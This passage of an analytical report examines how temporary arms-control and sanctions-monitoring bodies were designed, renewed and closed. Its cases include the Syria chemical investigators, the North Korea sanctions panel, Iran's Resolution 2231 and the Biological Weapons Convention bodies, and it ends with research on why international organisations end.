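Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the air base they thought the aircraft had flown from. These were reasonable questions about method. The Mechanism answered that the town was too dangerous and that it had enough other evidence. Japan's draft would have given members time to discuss the problem. According to the United Nations summary, it asked the Secretary-General to submit proposals on structure and methodology within 20 days, reflecting Council members' views. Russia vetoed that draft too, which suggests that it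 would not let the Mechanism continue while the sarin finding stood.

Because the Mechanism had an end date, Russia could close it alone by blocking its renewal, though it still could not get the investigation it said it wanted. Without an end date, Russia would have needed nine votes to change the Mechanism's methods or close it, and the Bolivian draft got only four.

### The team that replaced it

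The fact-finding mission survived because it belonged to the OPCW and did not depend on the Security Council. The OPCW's members could also avoid the veto, because their treaty lets a conference of all the parties decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia voted against, arguing that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that the decision intruded on the Council's role.

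The resulting Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma, and the Islamic State group for another mustard attack. The 2018 decision set no expiry date for this work, although members still have to approve the OPCW's budget.

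Almost 29 months passed between the end of the Mechanism and the new team's first report. The Saraqib and Douma attacks took place in early 2018, when neither the Council nor the OPCW had anyone assigned to name perpetrators. The Assad government also refused to let the team into Syria. Supporters of the investigation could revive it only because the OPCW already existed as a permanent organisation with its own laboratories, staff and voting rules. An interim body in a field with no such organisation would have nowhere comparable to send its work.

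### The Panel of Experts on North Korea

The Panel of Experts that assisted the Council's North Korea sanctions committee lasted much longer. From 12 June 2009 to 30 April 2024 it gathered and analysed information on how states were applying the sanctions and issued two reports a year, according to the Council meeting record *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (United Nations, 2025). It could not inspect anything inside North Korea. Its experts, who included Chinese and Russian nationals, relied on evidence such as shipping records, satellite images and reports from governments.

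The Council renewed the Panel every year from 2010 to 2023. The United Nations reported that the 2022 vote was unanimous, even though members then held an emergency debate on two North Korean missile launches. The 2022 resolution also stated the Council's intent to review the mandate five weeks before it next expired.

A body with a one-year term can therefore last almost fifteen years, but only if the Council votes to renew it many times. If each renewal carried a 5 per cent risk of failure, the body would have slightly less than an even chance of being renewed fourteen times (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). With three-year terms, it would need only four renewals in the same period, and its chance would be about 81 per cent. The actual risk changed over time. It was probably small until Russia began using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, which gave Russia a reason to stop the Panel's reports.

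Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) follows the last negotiation over the Panel's mandate through five drafts. China wanted the Panel to drop its midterm report and the sanctions committee to endorse the remaining report before the Council received it. Because the committee works by consensus, this would have let any member hold up the report. Russia asked for a sunset clause on the sanctions, which had no end date. Under its proposal, they would have lapsed each year unless the Council renewed them.

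The United States, which drafted the resolution, offered a compromise. The Panel would keep its midterm report, but the report would be confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members. The committee would brief the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, as China had asked. The draft also noted that the Council was prepared to review by 30 April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate. If that review had ended in disagreement, the sanctions would have continued, whereas under Russia's clause any permanent member could have ended them.

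On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for the draft to extend the Panel's mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said that the Panel had stopped carrying out its obligations, and that the sanctions no longer reflected realities, placed a heavy burden on North Korea's people and had not achieved their aims. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that many speakers replied that the veto fuelled suspicion and weakened the wider nuclear non-proliferation system. At the time, Russia was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, although the sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms. Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* quotes a joint statement in which five governments, including South Korea and the United States, accused Russia of trying to stop reports on its own violations.

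*Russia's Veto*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic effort against the sanctions, after Russia had stopped complying with them and blocked new resolutions. Russia may also have believed what it said about the burden on ordinary North Koreans, but the veto did not ease it. The veto ended the work of the people monitoring the sanctions and left the sanctions themselves in force.

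The sanctions committee also remained in place. It still reports every 90 days because the draft that would have lengthened the interval was not adopted. When Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) was published, the committee had no chair because Council members could not agree on how to allocate such posts for the year.

### Eleven states monitor from outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the Panel's reporting. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first report, the MSMT said that without the Panel there was no effective international mechanism for monitoring the sanctions. The team needs no mandate from the Council, so Russia cannot veto it.

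By late 2026 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team had published three reports. The first, dated 29 May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and appeared almost fifteen months after the Panel's last report. The second, dated 22 October 2025, covered cyber operations and North Koreans working remotely in IT, often for foreign companies. The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), presented it on behalf of all eleven governments. 38 North's outside analysis, *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), called it one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities and noted that the team had used information from private companies as well as from governments and public sources.

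The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September 2026. The Council had required every state to send North Korean workers home by 2019. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned North Korea's government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some news coverage gave only the top of the range. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), for example, put the number of workers at around 100,000.

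The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites. Much of its other evidence comes from the participating governments, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust. To compensate, the team gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and printed the replies that contained new information. This lets the accused states respond, but the team decides which replies are substantive enough to include.

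The team has more trouble with authority. None of its members is close to North Korea, China or Russia, and it has no standing in the Council's sanctions committee. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to feel that the team's reports carry less weight than those of a body with a Council mandate. The same forecast suggests that the team could admit more countries and explain more about how it works. North Korea called the September report illegal, but it had no more respect for the UN sanctions behind the report, so a Council mandate would not have changed its view.

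Chinese and Russian participation had made the Panel harder to dismiss, but it also led to disputes over what the Panel could report. During the 2024 talks, South Korea wanted the resolution to state that the Panel could report on individual missile launches, because some Panel members had questioned this. The eleven governments avoid such disputes by working only with states that already want the sanctions enforced.

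Their reports do lead to action among those states. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the EU issued a statement that highlighted the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). But the team estimates that all but about 600 to 1,280 of the workers are in China and Russia. The Panel could not force either country to send them home, but both had at least voted for its mandate for more than a decade.

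In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), the eleven governments urged the Council to restore the Panel "in the same strength and structure" as before. They also said their own team would continue to monitor the sanctions, but gave no date or condition for ending its work.

### Iran: a termination date and a dispute about it

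Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, endorsed an agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments and report to the agency's Board of Governors and the Security Council. Under paragraph 8, the whole resolution would end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

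The resolution also contained a procedure, usually called "snapback", for restoring the earlier sanctions. A party to the agreement could notify the Council of significant non-performance by Iran, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Under paragraph 9, the October 2025 termination would not take place if the sanctions had already returned.

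The procedure would expire with the resolution, so Iran's critics could use it only before then. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the end date. They had offered a delay if Iran let inspectors back in and resumed negotiations. Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months instead. On 19 September a draft continuing sanctions relief won only four votes, and a week later the Russian and Chinese extension also won four. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

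Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European states' notice had no legal effect because those states had broken the agreement and had not followed its dispute procedure. They concluded that no earlier measures had returned and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October as planned. The European states and the United States argued that the notice was valid and that paragraph 9 had cancelled the expiry. The drafters had set an exact expiry date but did not specify who would decide whether a notice was valid.

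Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA that its duty to report under Resolution 2231 had ended. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA Board, where no state has a veto, asked the agency for a report before each regular quarterly meeting, so reporting would continue whether or not the resolution had expired. The reports had to cover both Iran's permanent safeguards agreement and the relevant Council resolutions, and include details of Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, published the text of one such report, dated 13 November 2026, which the IAEA sent to the Board and the Security Council at the same time.

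Inspectors' access in Iran became worse. In 2021 Iran stopped applying most of the extra monitoring under the 2015 agreement. Inspectors left the country after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September set out procedures for resuming inspections. Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported that by November inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. On the day of the Board's vote, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that the Cairo agreement was over.

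A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to any other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the first strikes, inspectors had worked in Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA could no longer say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was, or whether anyone had diverted it. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

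The expiry date explains only a small part of this loss. Iran's safeguards agreement does not depend on Resolution 2231, and the IAEA insists that no state may suspend it. In November 2026 Iran argued that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it. That argument would be the same if the resolution had no end date. Iran also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Still, the deadline forced the Europeans to choose during a crisis over access, and the resulting dispute helped to end the one agreement that was bringing inspectors back.

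It also made the Council less useful for settling the matter. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The permanent members had disagreed since October 2025 about whether the Council still had an Iranian nuclear issue to consider.

### The case for expiry dates

Russia and China make a serious argument about accountability. The sanctions on North Korea date from 2006, and any permanent member can keep them in place indefinitely by vetoing their removal, whatever North Korea does and whatever the other fourteen members think. The Council's experience with Iraq shows that this can happen. An annual vote would force supporters of the sanctions to defend them, and China also wanted the Council to consider relief on humanitarian grounds. But under Russia's proposal, a single permanent member could have ended the sanctions by vetoing their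 renewal.

Monitors also need supervision. The Syrian investigators named perpetrators after the Council had threatened measures against violators, so members had good reason to examine how they reached their findings. A deadline gave critics a chance to be heard that they might not otherwise have had. In 2024 the United States rewrote its draft on North Korea several times and made concessions on reports and reviews. It would have had little need to do so if the Panel's mandate had been open-ended.

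A renewal vote is a poor way to correct a body's mistakes, however, because a veto can only shut the body down. Russia criticized the sarin investigation in 2017 and the Panel in 2024, but neither was improved as a result. The state with the veto may also have an interest in what the monitors find. Russia was an ally of the Syrian government, and the Panel was investigating Russia's arms trade with North Korea. A rule that lets a majority of members demand an outside audit or replace a body's leadership would address the complaint about accountability without letting one interested state end the work.

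Another argument for fixed terms is that the Council would not have approved some of these bodies without them. This is very likely true for Iran, since the end date was part of the bargain and promised Iran that its special treatment would stop. For Syria, it is an inference from the circumstances. Russia voted for a one-year body that might blame its ally, and soon did, but it is hard to imagine Russia accepting a body that it could never close alone.

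If that is right, it is fairer to compare the Mechanism with having no investigators in 2015 than with a permanent body. In little more than two years it assigned responsibility for six attacks, four of them to the Syrian government, and Russia's vetoes did not undo those findings. The OPCW's members did not have to accept an expiry date to get their own team in 2018, because the decision needed a two-thirds majority and only 24 members voted against it.

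## The Biological Weapons Convention: small mandates renewed at review conferences

After Russia's vetoes closed the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW's members could restart the work by a two-thirds vote, but nobody could have done the same for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans their development, production and stockpiling but has no formal verification arrangements and no organisation to run them. Its parties have relied on temporary bodies instead, and decide by consensus what each one may do and for how long.

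The states parties make most of these decisions at review conferences, held about every five years. Each conference should go through the convention article by article and then decide which groups will meet before the next conference, for how many days and on what subjects. A body whose term runs from one conference to the next is therefore due for review at the same meeting where its term expires.

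The conferences have not been very dependable. The fifth, in 2001, broke up without a result. The eighth, in 2016, could not agree on a work programme and left the job to the parties' annual meeting in 2017, according to Richard Guthrie's report for CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The pandemic then delayed the ninth conference from 2021 to the end of 2022. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that on the last day the parties failed to agree on a final declaration about how the convention was working, but adopted separate decisions that kept the temporary work going. The parties can evidently renew a body without agreeing on the state of the treaty, which helps the body survive but makes the review less useful.

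### The Ad Hoc Group: a mandate that nobody ended

The parties first treated verification as a technical question. In 1991 their third review conference asked a group of government experts "to identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint". This mandate was about as narrow as that of the seismologists who prepared for the test ban. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and adopted their report by consensus.

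The third conference had also attached a review trigger, which required the convention's depositary governments to convene a conference to examine the report if a majority of the parties asked for one. A majority did, and 79 parties met in September 1994, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994). This kind of trigger prevents a single objector from blocking the examination of a report, although the 1994 conference itself still worked by consensus.

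The 1994 conference created the Ad Hoc Group. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (1994), a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming the decision, gives the group's objective as "to consider appropriate measures" for a legally binding instrument. In practice this meant negotiating a verification protocol to add to the convention. More than 50 states regularly sent government delegations to the group's meetings. The group could write rules for future inspectors, but it had no inspectorate and could not carry out inspections itself.

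The group was supposed to finish before the fifth review conference in November 2001. That July, the United States rejected the draft protocol and ruled out further negotiations. Rissanen (2001) recounts in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that the 24th and last scheduled session ended in the early hours of 18 August without a protocol or even an agreed report.

The deadline does not seem to have caused the failure, because the United States objected to the protocol's content. John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told the review conference that the draft would have given states seeking biological weapons "a stamp of approval". The EU wanted the group's mandate to remain "fully in force" but did not ask for a new session. Russia wanted a session in the first half of 2002, and Iran thought another year would be enough to finish.

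Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed that the final declaration terminate the group's mandate. The other delegations were angry about both the proposal and its timing. To avoid outright failure, the 91 parties present adjourned for almost a year, according to *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002).

The Ad Hoc Group's mandate apparently still exists. When the ninth review conference created a new working group in 2022, it stated that this did not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate. The parties would have had little reason to say this if they had already ended the mandate.

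The consensus rule explains why the group has a mandate but does not meet. Adopting a protocol and terminating the mandate both required everyone's agreement, so one state could stop the negotiation but could not end the mandate. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), Guthrie argues that without the consensus rule the group could have carried on, as several delegations wanted at the time. He is probably right that the talks could have continued, but it is less clear how much the resulting protocol would have verified, since inspectors would have had no right to enter American laboratories.

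### The Implementation Support Unit

At the 2001 conference several governments asked for a modest standing structure, since the convention had no organisation of its own. They got one, the Implementation Support Unit, after the sixth review conference in 2006. It belongs to the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, lists the unit's tasks as administrative support for the parties' meetings, help with carrying out the convention and attracting new parties, and the exchange of confidence-building measures, which are reports by states on their own relevant activities.

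None of these tasks involves checking whether the reports are true. Before the ninth conference, for example, the unit prepared a background paper on whether parties were complying with their obligations, but the parties had told it to compile the paper from information they submitted themselves.

*What's Next?*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the convention's Implementation Support Unit in 2022 as having three people. That year's review conference added one full-time post, "only for the period from 2023 to 2027". The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* names five staff members and an intern. States may give the unit extra money, but it must disclose this in its annual report and spend it only on its existing tasks, so donations cannot widen its mandate.

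All parties share the unit's regular costs, using the UN's scale of contributions adjusted for the convention's membership. Under UN rules, the money has to arrive before a meeting can take place, so late payments can delay everyone's work. The parties set up a reserve fund in 2018 to cover short gaps in funding. In 2022 they gave the unit's staff contracts priority for the fund, which gives the unit some protection from the kind of arrears that affect the test-ban commission.

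Each review conference since 2006 has renewed the unit, including the one in 2016 that could not agree on a work programme. Its current term runs to 2027, when the tenth conference is to evaluate its performance and review its mandate. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them could end the unit by refusing to renew it. More states hold this veto than held the one that closed the Panel of Experts on North Korea. None has used it so far, probably because governments have little to gain from closing a unit that arranges meetings and circulates forms and, unlike the Panel, makes no findings about any state.

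A delayed review conference may be a bigger threat to the unit than a veto. The ninth conference took place a year later than planned. If the tenth slipped from 2027 into 2028, the parties would have to extend the unit's term in some other way, presumably at an annual meeting. Those meetings have been purely procedural since 2022 because Russia objects to how observers may take part and has blocked adoption of the rules of procedure. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) reported that the regional groups could not nominate a chairperson that year. In December 2025 the parties ended a three-day meeting after one day, but they agreed on dates for the following year's sessions, so they could probably also agree to extend the unit's term without other changes.

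### The Working Group and its sixty days

In 2022 the ninth review conference put verification back on the agenda by creating the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention. The group is to "identify, examine and develop specific and effective measures", some of which may be legally binding, but it can only recommend them to the parties. It must design the measures to support research and economic development. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects, alongside scientific developments, confidence-building, national laws, assistance to states under attack, cooperation on peaceful biology, and the convention's institutions and finances. The group has a chairperson, two vice-chairpersons and the help of the support unit, but no staff of its own.

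The mandate sets two time limits. The conference urged the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but the group could continue past that date, and did. The conference also allotted the group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, or sixty days in all, and approved cost estimates for the same period. This second limit is firmer because the group would need a new decision to meet for more than sixty days.

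By December 2024 the group had failed to agree on one important recommendation, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A year later it ended its seventh session without a final report. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, then used the remaining days to work through a single draft paragraph by paragraph. The progress figures come from CBW Events. The first counts only formally agreed text, while the other two also include text agreed in informal talks.

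| End of session | Share of the draft agreed | Days left of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about half | 15 |
| February 2026 | 75 per cent | 10 |
| August 2026 | 93.5 per cent | 5 |

The draft is further from finished than the percentages suggest. The parties have agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they will accept the whole document, and no party is bound if they do not. In August, Meyer also postponed the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meetings. Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that most delegations broadly support the draft, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also had difficulties with wording on legally binding verification and on who may pay for assistance.

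The last five days are set for 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and is due to choose dates for the tenth review conference, which must be held no later than 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the ninth conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks many governments would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks if these fail. He also points out that negotiators tend to make their final compromises only when time is short, so five days may be enough.

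Even success would leave the convention without verification. The parties broadly agree that the tenth conference should set up another open-ended group to discuss verification, but they disagree about what the group should cover. The United States proposed concentrating on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, while others want to cover every provision, including the one on peaceful cooperation. Some delegations hold that only legally binding verification can work, and others would add voluntary measures to a binding core.

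The draft would create two lasting mechanisms, one to advise the parties on science and the other to coordinate assistance. In February, some delegations wanted the mechanisms to lapse unless each review conference renewed them, while others wanted them to continue by default until a conference ended them. Because the parties decide by consensus, a lone objector could close a mechanism under the first rule or keep it running under the second. Renewal also requires a conference that can reach agreement. Two of the five held between 2001 and 2022 ended their scheduled sessions without a work programme, and delegations have already asked whether a deadlocked conference would stall the mechanisms for five years.

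### Too small, or too divided?

The support unit's narrow mandate and regular renewals almost certainly helped it survive. A state that disliked an international inspectorate could accept a few administrators for five years, knowing that it could then reconsider. The same restrictions may seem to have kept the convention from having any verification.

But a larger unit would not have verified much either. Even with a hundred inspectors in 2006, it would have had no right to visit a laboratory, because the convention does not oblige any state to admit inspectors. Only a new agreement could create that obligation. The Ad Hoc Group had a mandate to draft one and worked on it for more than six years, but failed because governments disagreed about the result. The disagreement went beyond the American rejection. Rissanen notes that China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan, which were eager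 to resume talks after the collapse, had earlier resisted moving to the chairman's compromise text.

Biology also makes the task harder than it was for the test-ban experts. The convention bans materials and equipment according to their purpose, so the same culture of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine programme and illegal in a weapons programme. An inspector in a laboratory would have to judge the purpose of the work, whereas a seismic station can detect an explosion from another continent. Governments disagree about how much access inspectors should have to make that judgement.

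The small mandates did more damage to preparation. UNIDIR describes verification as largely marginalised within the convention after 2001. The test-ban experts spent two decades improving their methods while governments argued, but the support unit had no comparable task, and the Ad Hoc Group was not meeting. The parties could, for example, have asked the unit to organise trials of sampling methods at sites volunteered by governments. This would also have needed consensus, but they had agreed on a technical study in 1991, before deciding whether they wanted a protocol.

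Short programmes also make it hard to retain what people have learned. Before the ninth conference, diplomats received a lot of help understanding how scientific advice works in other treaties. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie estimates that by February 2026 only a handful of the people negotiating the new science mechanism had received that help, because the other diplomats who received it had moved to new posts.

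The experts who met in 1992 had instructions to "identify and examine" verification measures, and the Working Group's instructions thirty years later begin with almost the same words. If the parties create the next group in 2027 and it reports to the following review conference, due in 2032, they will have been returning to the question of verification for forty years.

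## What the cases share, and what counts of organisations and mandates add

States have tried most of the devices for limiting an interim body, but seldom the same device twice under similar conditions. The table compares the results. In its last two rows, the Seabed Authority's cut-off applied to a class of membership and the end date in the Iran resolution applied to the resolution itself, rather than to the life of a body.

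| Case and starting year | Device | Default rule | Could one state settle the outcome? | Length planned; actual | How it ended | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban experts, 1976 | Limited first mandate, then no limit | Continued, from 1979 | Probably, as the Geneva forum worked by consensus | None set; 20 years | The test-ban commission took over the work | Methods, trial network, leading experts |
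| Chemical weapons commission, 1993 | End tied to first conference | Continued until the conference | No | About 2 years; just over 4 | The conference met | Functions and property, in the OPCW |
| Test-ban commission, 1996 | End tied to first conference | Continues until the conference | Yes, any of 44 states by not ratifying | None set; 30 years so far | Still at work | |
| First Iraq inspectors (UNSCOM), 1991 | Deadlines for tasks only | Continued | Yes, a permanent member could keep it open | A few months; almost 9 years | The Council replaced it | Assets and archives, in UNMOVIC |
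| Second Iraq inspectors (UNMOVIC), 1999 | Work programme for the Council to approve | Continued | Yes, a permanent member could keep it open | None set; 7½ years | The Council voted to end it | Archives, but no home for the expertise |
| Syria investigators, 2015 | One-year term | Closed | Yes, a permanent member could close it | 1 year; just over 2 | Russian vetoes | Findings; the OPCW later resumed the work |
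| North Korea panel, 2009 | One-year terms | Closed | Yes, a permanent member could close it | 1 year; almost 15 | Russian veto | The sanctions; eleven states report on them |
| Biological weapons Ad Hoc Group, 1994 | Target date | Mandate continued | Yes, any party could stop the talks or keep the mandate | About 7 years; almost 7 at work | The United States rejected the draft | A mandate without meetings |
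| Biological weapons support unit, 2006 | Terms of about five years | Closes | Yes, any party could close it | 5 years; 20 so far | Still at work | |
| Biological weapons Working Group, 2022 | Sixty days of meetings | Stops meeting | Yes, any party could refuse more days | 4 years; not yet complete | Last five days set for December 2026 | |
| Provisional Seabed membership, 1994 | Fixed last date | Lapsed | No | Up to 4 years; 4 | Eight states lost membership | The Authority |
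| Iran resolution, 2015 | Fixed end date | Ended | Yes, a permanent member could veto an extension | 10 years; about 10 | Disputed | IAEA reporting |

### Patterns in the table

The chemical weapons commission and provisional Seabed membership are the only two cases that ended without dispute under a clause in their founding terms. They are also the only two in which no single state could settle the outcome. The chemical weapons treaty needed 65 ratifications to enter into force, but none had to come from a particular state, and the Seabed Authority's Council could not extend provisional membership past the final date.

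The length of a body's first term is a poor guide to how long it will last. The chemical weapons commission lasted about twice as long as its planners had hoped, and the North Korea panel lasted almost fifteen times as long as its first term. Most of this extra time was not mandate drift, because the Council voted for every year the panel worked beyond its first term, and the chemical weapons commission was still waiting for the event its founders had named. UNMOVIC, which had no term, is the clearest case of a body outliving its purpose.

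None of these bodies closed because a scheduled review found its work complete. This may only be because founders rarely arranged reviews to check whether the work was complete. The Council scheduled no such review for its Iraq inspectors, and the biological weapons support unit has been renewed at every review so far.

A body's work continued most smoothly when another organisation was ready to take it over. The OPCW took over the work of the chemical weapons commission and the Syrian investigators, but no organisation took over UNMOVIC's training and roster of experts.

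All of this rests on a dozen cases that are not independent. The Security Council designed five of them, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention designed three more under the same consensus rule. The bodies also did very different things, from searching missile factories to arranging meetings. The two preparatory commissions come closest to a controlled comparison, because they had almost the same end clause but different rules for entry into force. But their treaties also differed in what they required, since one made states destroy weapons they held and the other only made them stop testing weapons.

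### How often international organisations end

Larger samples can correct for the habit of studying only famous cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, complains that scholars have written a great deal about why NATO survived the Cold War without comparing it to alliances that dissolved. Her dataset covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015.

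This percentage mixes organisations that had almost two centuries in which to fail with others that had only ten years, so she also used survival analysis, which accounts for how long each organisation had existed before it ended. Organisations with worldwide membership survived better than regional ones, and those with several broad functions better than those with a narrow purpose.

A follow-up paper, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), combined the statistics with historical case studies and found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of organisations ending. Organisations ended at the highest rates in the 1930s and 1940s, followed by the 1910s and the 1990s, all decades of war, depression or the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. The risk was greatest in an organisation's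 first three decades and levelled off at around fifty years.

A verification body does technical work on a security problem, so it is hard to say which of these two groups it resembles more. Her 2018 results suggest that the difference also matters for what happens after an organisation closes. Security organisations tended to end during upheavals, without a replacement, whereas technical ones often ended in peacetime and gave way to new organisations with similar tasks. On the other measures, a new verification body with few members and one narrow task would belong to the groups most likely to close. The age effect may arise partly because organisations that few governments value close early, so those that reach fifty had stronger support from the start.

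Some organisations end without anyone formally dissolving them. For example, the commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again after Germany withdrew from the conventions on its international rivers in 1936. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts long disuse, usually of ten years or more, as one of five ways an organisation can end, alongside treaty expiry, dissolution, replacement and merger. By that standard, the biological weapons Ad Hoc Group, which stopped meeting in 2001, ended years ago, even though the parties stated in 2022 that its mandate was unchanged.

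Her dataset leaves out most interim bodies, which seriously limits its use for judging them. She counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She excluded provisional tribunals such as the one for the former Yugoslavia, because their founders never meant them to be permanent. She also excluded bodies created by existing organisations, which rules out the Security Council's inspectors and experts. She cites an older count by Shanks and colleagues, covering 1981 to 1992, in which bodies of this second kind ended at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states. The 39 per cent figure may therefore understate how often bodies like these end.

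### Staff size and flexible treaties

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects how long it lasts. They drew a random sample of 150 organisations that existed at some time between 1815 and 2014, stratified to represent different groups. Unlike most earlier researchers, they separated organisations that ended outright from those that states replaced with a successor or merged into another. The chemical weapons commission, for example, would count as replaced.

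Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of outright death, and organisations with larger secretariats survived better. This fits the expectation that staff can work to keep their organisation alive. Flexibility written into treaties had no detectable effect, although it had been expected to help organisations survive because members who can renegotiate the terms have less reason to leave. Replacement was more likely where members' preferences diverged or the organisation had weak institutions.

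Debre and Dijkstra define flexibility much more broadly than sunset clauses, so this does not prove that sunset clauses fail. Their definition includes rules on withdrawal and amendment and the precision of the treaty's wording, with sunset clauses as one example of a provision that allows renegotiation. They also expected such clauses to prolong an organisation's life, whereas the founders of an interim body usually want the opposite. If expiry dates ended some organisations and gave others a chance to adapt, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

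If a large secretariat helps an organisation survive, as the finding on staff suggests, a cap on staff might do more to keep a body temporary than a sunset clause. One reason, according to organisation theorists, is that staff who have finished their task tend to look for new ones. The cases do not fit this very well. The biological weapons support unit had only three people in 2022 but had already lasted sixteen years. The chemical weapons commission closed on schedule although it had 229 authorised posts, and the head of UNMOVIC repeatedly asked the Council to decide what would finish his work.

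A large staff may also be a sign of support from major powers. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a good argument that organisations are strong because major powers invest in them and would probably survive anyway, but they do not try to settle the question. If that argument is right, capping the staff of a body that powerful states want would save money without making the body easier to close.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments negotiate flexible terms when they cannot predict how an agreement will turn out. Debre and Dijkstra quote her claim that "agreements designed to accommodate uncertainty are less likely to be reneged upon". On this view, an expiry date can keep states committed for a fixed term when they would not risk an unlimited obligation. Flexible agreements would also start out in less predictable conditions than others, so simply comparing how long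 each kind lasts would make flexibility look worse than it is.

### The UN's count of its own mandates

The UN's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) found that more than 85 per cent of active UN mandates lack instructions on review or termination. It counted as active the nearly 4,000 resolutions and other documents that UN departments cited in support of their 2026 budgets. Many of these create no body, and about 55 per cent include a request for a report. The 85 per cent figure therefore describes how states draft mandates in general, and is weak evidence of how they draft mandates for inspectors.

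According to the same review, the UN Secretariat served more than 240 committees, forums and other bodies in 2025, eight more than ten years earlier. In that decade states created more than 60 bodies and discontinued more than 50, equal to at least a fifth of the number that existed at the start. UN bodies evidently do close, even though most mandates contain no instruction to end them, but states create more than they discontinue.

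There is also some evidence of renewal by habit. More than half of the General Assembly resolutions adopted on recurring subjects since 2010 were extremely or very similar in wording to earlier versions. The Secretary-General cautioned that repetition can be useful and that a small change of wording can matter a great deal in practice. He also noted that states tend to renew mandates by default even when the review instructions are clear, a problem that more review clauses would not solve.

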